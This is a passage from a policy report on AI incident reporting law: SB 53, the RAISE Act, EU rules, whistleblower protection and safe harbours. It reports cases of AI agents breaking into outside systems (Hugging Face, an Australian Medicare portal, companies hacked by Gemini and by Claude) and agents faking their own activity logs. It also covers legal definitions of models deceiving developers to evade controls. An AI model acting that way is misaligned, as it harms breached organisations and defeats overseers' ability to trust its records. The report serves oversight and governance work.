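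Several lawyers said the Capital One case had changed their practice. One estimated that clients received a written report about 75% of the time before the ruling and less than 25% of the time after it. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

When lawyers do allow a report, they often edit it. One lawyer gives investigators guidelines such as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a particular server described as vulnerable in a report.

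Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator suggests nine improvements and the client makes only three, victims of the next attack can argue that one of the other six would have prevented it. Google's workbook requires a postmortem to list repairs, with an owner for each. A defence lawyer would see that list as evidence of what the company knew it should do.

Some lawyers thought giving recommendations orally was enough. The investigators mostly disagreed, because staff leave and technical advice is hard to remember. One pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a document, a company's technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs.

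Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the client's security had been good, and less willing if it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. Companies therefore tend to keep the least detailed records of the failures they most need to learn from. This supports the suspicion that CrowdStrike disclosed less about its management than GitLab did partly because of legal risk.

Interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove that one ruling caused them. Investigators may also overvalue the reports they are paid to write. The study covered cyberattacks, not misbehaving AI, but AI companies use some of the same investigators. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI's lawyers hired after the Hugging Face breach, reported that outside lawyers had directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

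### What the reporting laws require

A legal duty to report limits a company's freedom to stay silent. The table compares two American state laws with two sets of European rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Original start date was August 2026; covers only "high-risk" systems | Yes, for companies that sign it |
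| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which usually involves death, injury or catastrophic damage | Same definition as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm |
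| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| Confidentiality and use | Exempt from public records requests; officials may share it within government; no bar on using it against the company | Attorney general enforces the Act; private parties cannot sue under it | Authorities must protect confidential information | Not public; can lead to an investigation of the company |
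| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Yes, mainly for staff who manage serious risks | None in the Act | EU whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law |

The California column comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the state definitions with Article 73. The code's deadlines are in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the act's start date and the new office, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes enforcement.

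Article 73 is of limited use for the incidents at AI developers because it covers high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

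Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They write that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, since it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

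California requires very little detail in a report. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information. OpenAI could have met these requirements without mentioning the advice its on-call staff gave on 27 June or the decision to restart the tests. A California developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

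The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. From January 2027 the emergency office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incidents. As in Denmark, outsiders will learn about patterns of failure but not what happened to a particular victim. Because there are only a few large developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

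### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

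SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
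- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception was the only remaining ground for mandatory reporting. Soon after OpenAI's first announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though little public information was available. The exception for tests that provoke deception arguably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach was far from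 causing mass injury.

The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, outside reviewers found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. But OpenAI could still argue that the breach did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that this test is circular. A company has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report, but those are often the questions an investigation needs to answer. The company also judges first, so if it decides that an incident does not qualify, the state may never hear of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

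State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The earlier bill would also have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill but asked California to toughen SB 53 after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

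New York's law would not have closed the gap, and neither would a similar Illinois law that also starts in 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, so companies would still not have to report incidents outside it.

### What the White House has asked for

The federal government has used a broader definition, but without a clear legal duty to report. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House told AI developers in October 2026 to report incidents immediately, and its task force on advanced AI then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

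The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are harmed. The Hugging Face breach would clearly count. The practices also cover control near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one.

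Developers that follow these practices will preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and analyse root causes. They will also strengthen their controls before restarting a system, which OpenAI did not do well enough before 7 July. These steps would produce much more useful reports than ones covering only California's four items. But Hoefer points out that a report showing what engineers knew, and when, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

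Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. Voluntary reporting has been uneven, as two of their examples show. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, but Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

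OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest laws could require a brief notice first and a fuller report later. This would have suited the Australian case, since the government needed to know about the breach long before it needed a complete explanation.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

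An employee might report an incident even if the company decides not to. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

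This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another job who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

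SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients. These include the attorney general, federal authorities, and the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not journalists or private research groups. SB 53 would therefore probably not protect the conversations with METR over which Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), adopted that January, has a similar gap. OpenAI promises not to punish anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith, and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first. But the only outside authorities the policy describes are government bodies, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

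New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, although earlier versions did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. EU law protects a wide group of people, including former employees, contractors and job applicants. It sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

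### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Its central proposal is to require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell a regulator about the agents' activity in late June or early July, before they reached Hugging Face. The regulator could then have asked why the tests were still running, which might have changed the outcome.

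It is difficult to decide which events should be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. That could include an enormous number of events at a company running millions of AI agents. Anthropic's search for break-ins, for example, flagged millions of records and found four serious incidents. A regulator that received every such record would learn very little. Denmark addressed this problem by publishing lists of reportable events. Regulators could do the same for AI, perhaps starting with agents that leave a test environment or take over an internal service. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports for less urgent events.

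Kara's second major proposal is that independent investigators examine incidents and near misses that are serious enough. The EU does not require this, and California's emergency office only has to review the reports it receives. OpenAI chose which questions and dates its outside reviewers could examine, whereas an official investigator could ask who had approved the restart. Investigators would need the relevant records, so Kara also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve.

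The remaining proposals include better ways to identify whose agent caused an incident, which would have helped the owners of the German website DSEwiki. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. Outsiders can rarely check this from the companies' own reports.

Finally, Kara recommends trying safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour is a legal promise to exempt those who report an incident from some penalty, or not to use the report against them.

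### The case for a safe harbour

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that developers hesitate to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. It suggests protecting them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The privilege study lends some support to this argument, since it found lawyers discouraging written reports for the same reason. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also argues that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, but it recommends making reports less burdensome to file and controlling conflicts of interest.

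American courts disagree about whether a company that gives a privileged document to a regulator can still keep it from private plaintiffs. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise sending the regulator as little as possible. In 2022, when Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyberattacks, it specified that reporting them would not waive privilege. SB 53 has no such clause, so a California developer that submits a frank analysis risks losing privilege over it.

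### The objection from the people harmed

One objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect a company from the people it has hurt. Those people did not agree to give up their claims in exchange for better information, and they may never see that information. Harmed patients already face a similar problem with confidential hospital reports. The strength of the objection depends on what protection the law provides.

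| Promise to a company that reports | What the people harmed lose |
|---|---|
| Reporting does not waive privilege | Little, because the company could have kept the document private anyway |
| Nobody can use the report as evidence in court | A convenient account of the failure, though they can still seek logs and question staff |
| The regulator waives its fines | Usually no money, because fines go to the state, but some deterrence |
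| Nobody can sue for damages over the incident | Their compensation |

The last promise is much harder to justify than the others. As in aviation, it takes nothing from victims when it covers near misses, but it gains a regulator little when it covers accidents the regulator would have heard about anyway. AI incidents complicate this argument because victims do not always notice them. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 did not know that Claude had broken into their systems, so a promise of immunity might have revealed something they would otherwise never have learned. But a state could encourage such reports by waiving fines while still letting victims bring claims.

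The danger behind a near miss can also cause an accident later. Suppose OpenAI had reported the June alert under a safe harbour and then carried on testing. If the law had barred all claims arising from a reported problem, Hugging Face could have recovered nothing, even though the report would have shown that OpenAI had been warned. A law that protected only the report would still have let Hugging Face demand OpenAI's internal messages from June. A sensible rule would also end the protection if the company failed to act on the danger it had reported.

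Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise along these lines for cyberattacks. They would make material produced during an investigation confidential whether or not lawyers were involved, so that investigators could write frankly and share their advice with engineers. In return, the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Victims would lose access to some internal discussion but could count on receiving certain facts. Deciding which analysis to disclose would be hard, since companies would want to classify the most damaging parts as internal.

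Nobody has shown that a safe harbour would make AI companies more candid. Denmark's experience is only a rough guide, because its law dealt mainly with individuals. A company may also stay silent because it fears losing customers or embarrassing itself before a share sale, and a safe harbour would not remove those fears. Kara's suggestion to test a safe harbour is therefore reasonable, provided the regulator checks whether reports become more informative as well as more numerous.

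### Immunity for staff and immunity for companies

The Danish law protected the pilot or controller who reported a mistake, whereas IAPS's proposal would protect the company. Either the individual or the organisation can easily be protected without the other. A company with complete immunity could still dismiss the engineer whose honest account it had sent to the regulator. Conversely, the University of Michigan's hospitals pay for injuries from their own funds and usually keep individual doctors out of the settlement.

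Protecting staff addresses the problem Allspaw described, that frightened engineers do not tell their employer what happened. The people harmed lose relatively little, because an engineer could rarely afford to compensate them and the company remains liable. Protection for companies is for cases where managers and lawyers know what happened but do not pass it on. OpenAI's staff had already told colleagues about the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, so immunity for engineers alone would probably not have brought them to a regulator's attention.

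Whistleblower laws don't fully protect engineers who report their own mistakes. If an engineer at a California developer accidentally turns off a safeguard and reports the danger, SB 53 may stop the company from punishing the engineer for reporting it. But the company can still discipline the engineer for the mistake if it can prove it would have done so without the report. Denmark's immunity covered the mistake itself, but only against punishment by the state. An AI law based on it would have to bind employers too, and would need exceptions for recklessness and concealment. Such a law could protect engineers without reducing the company's liability.
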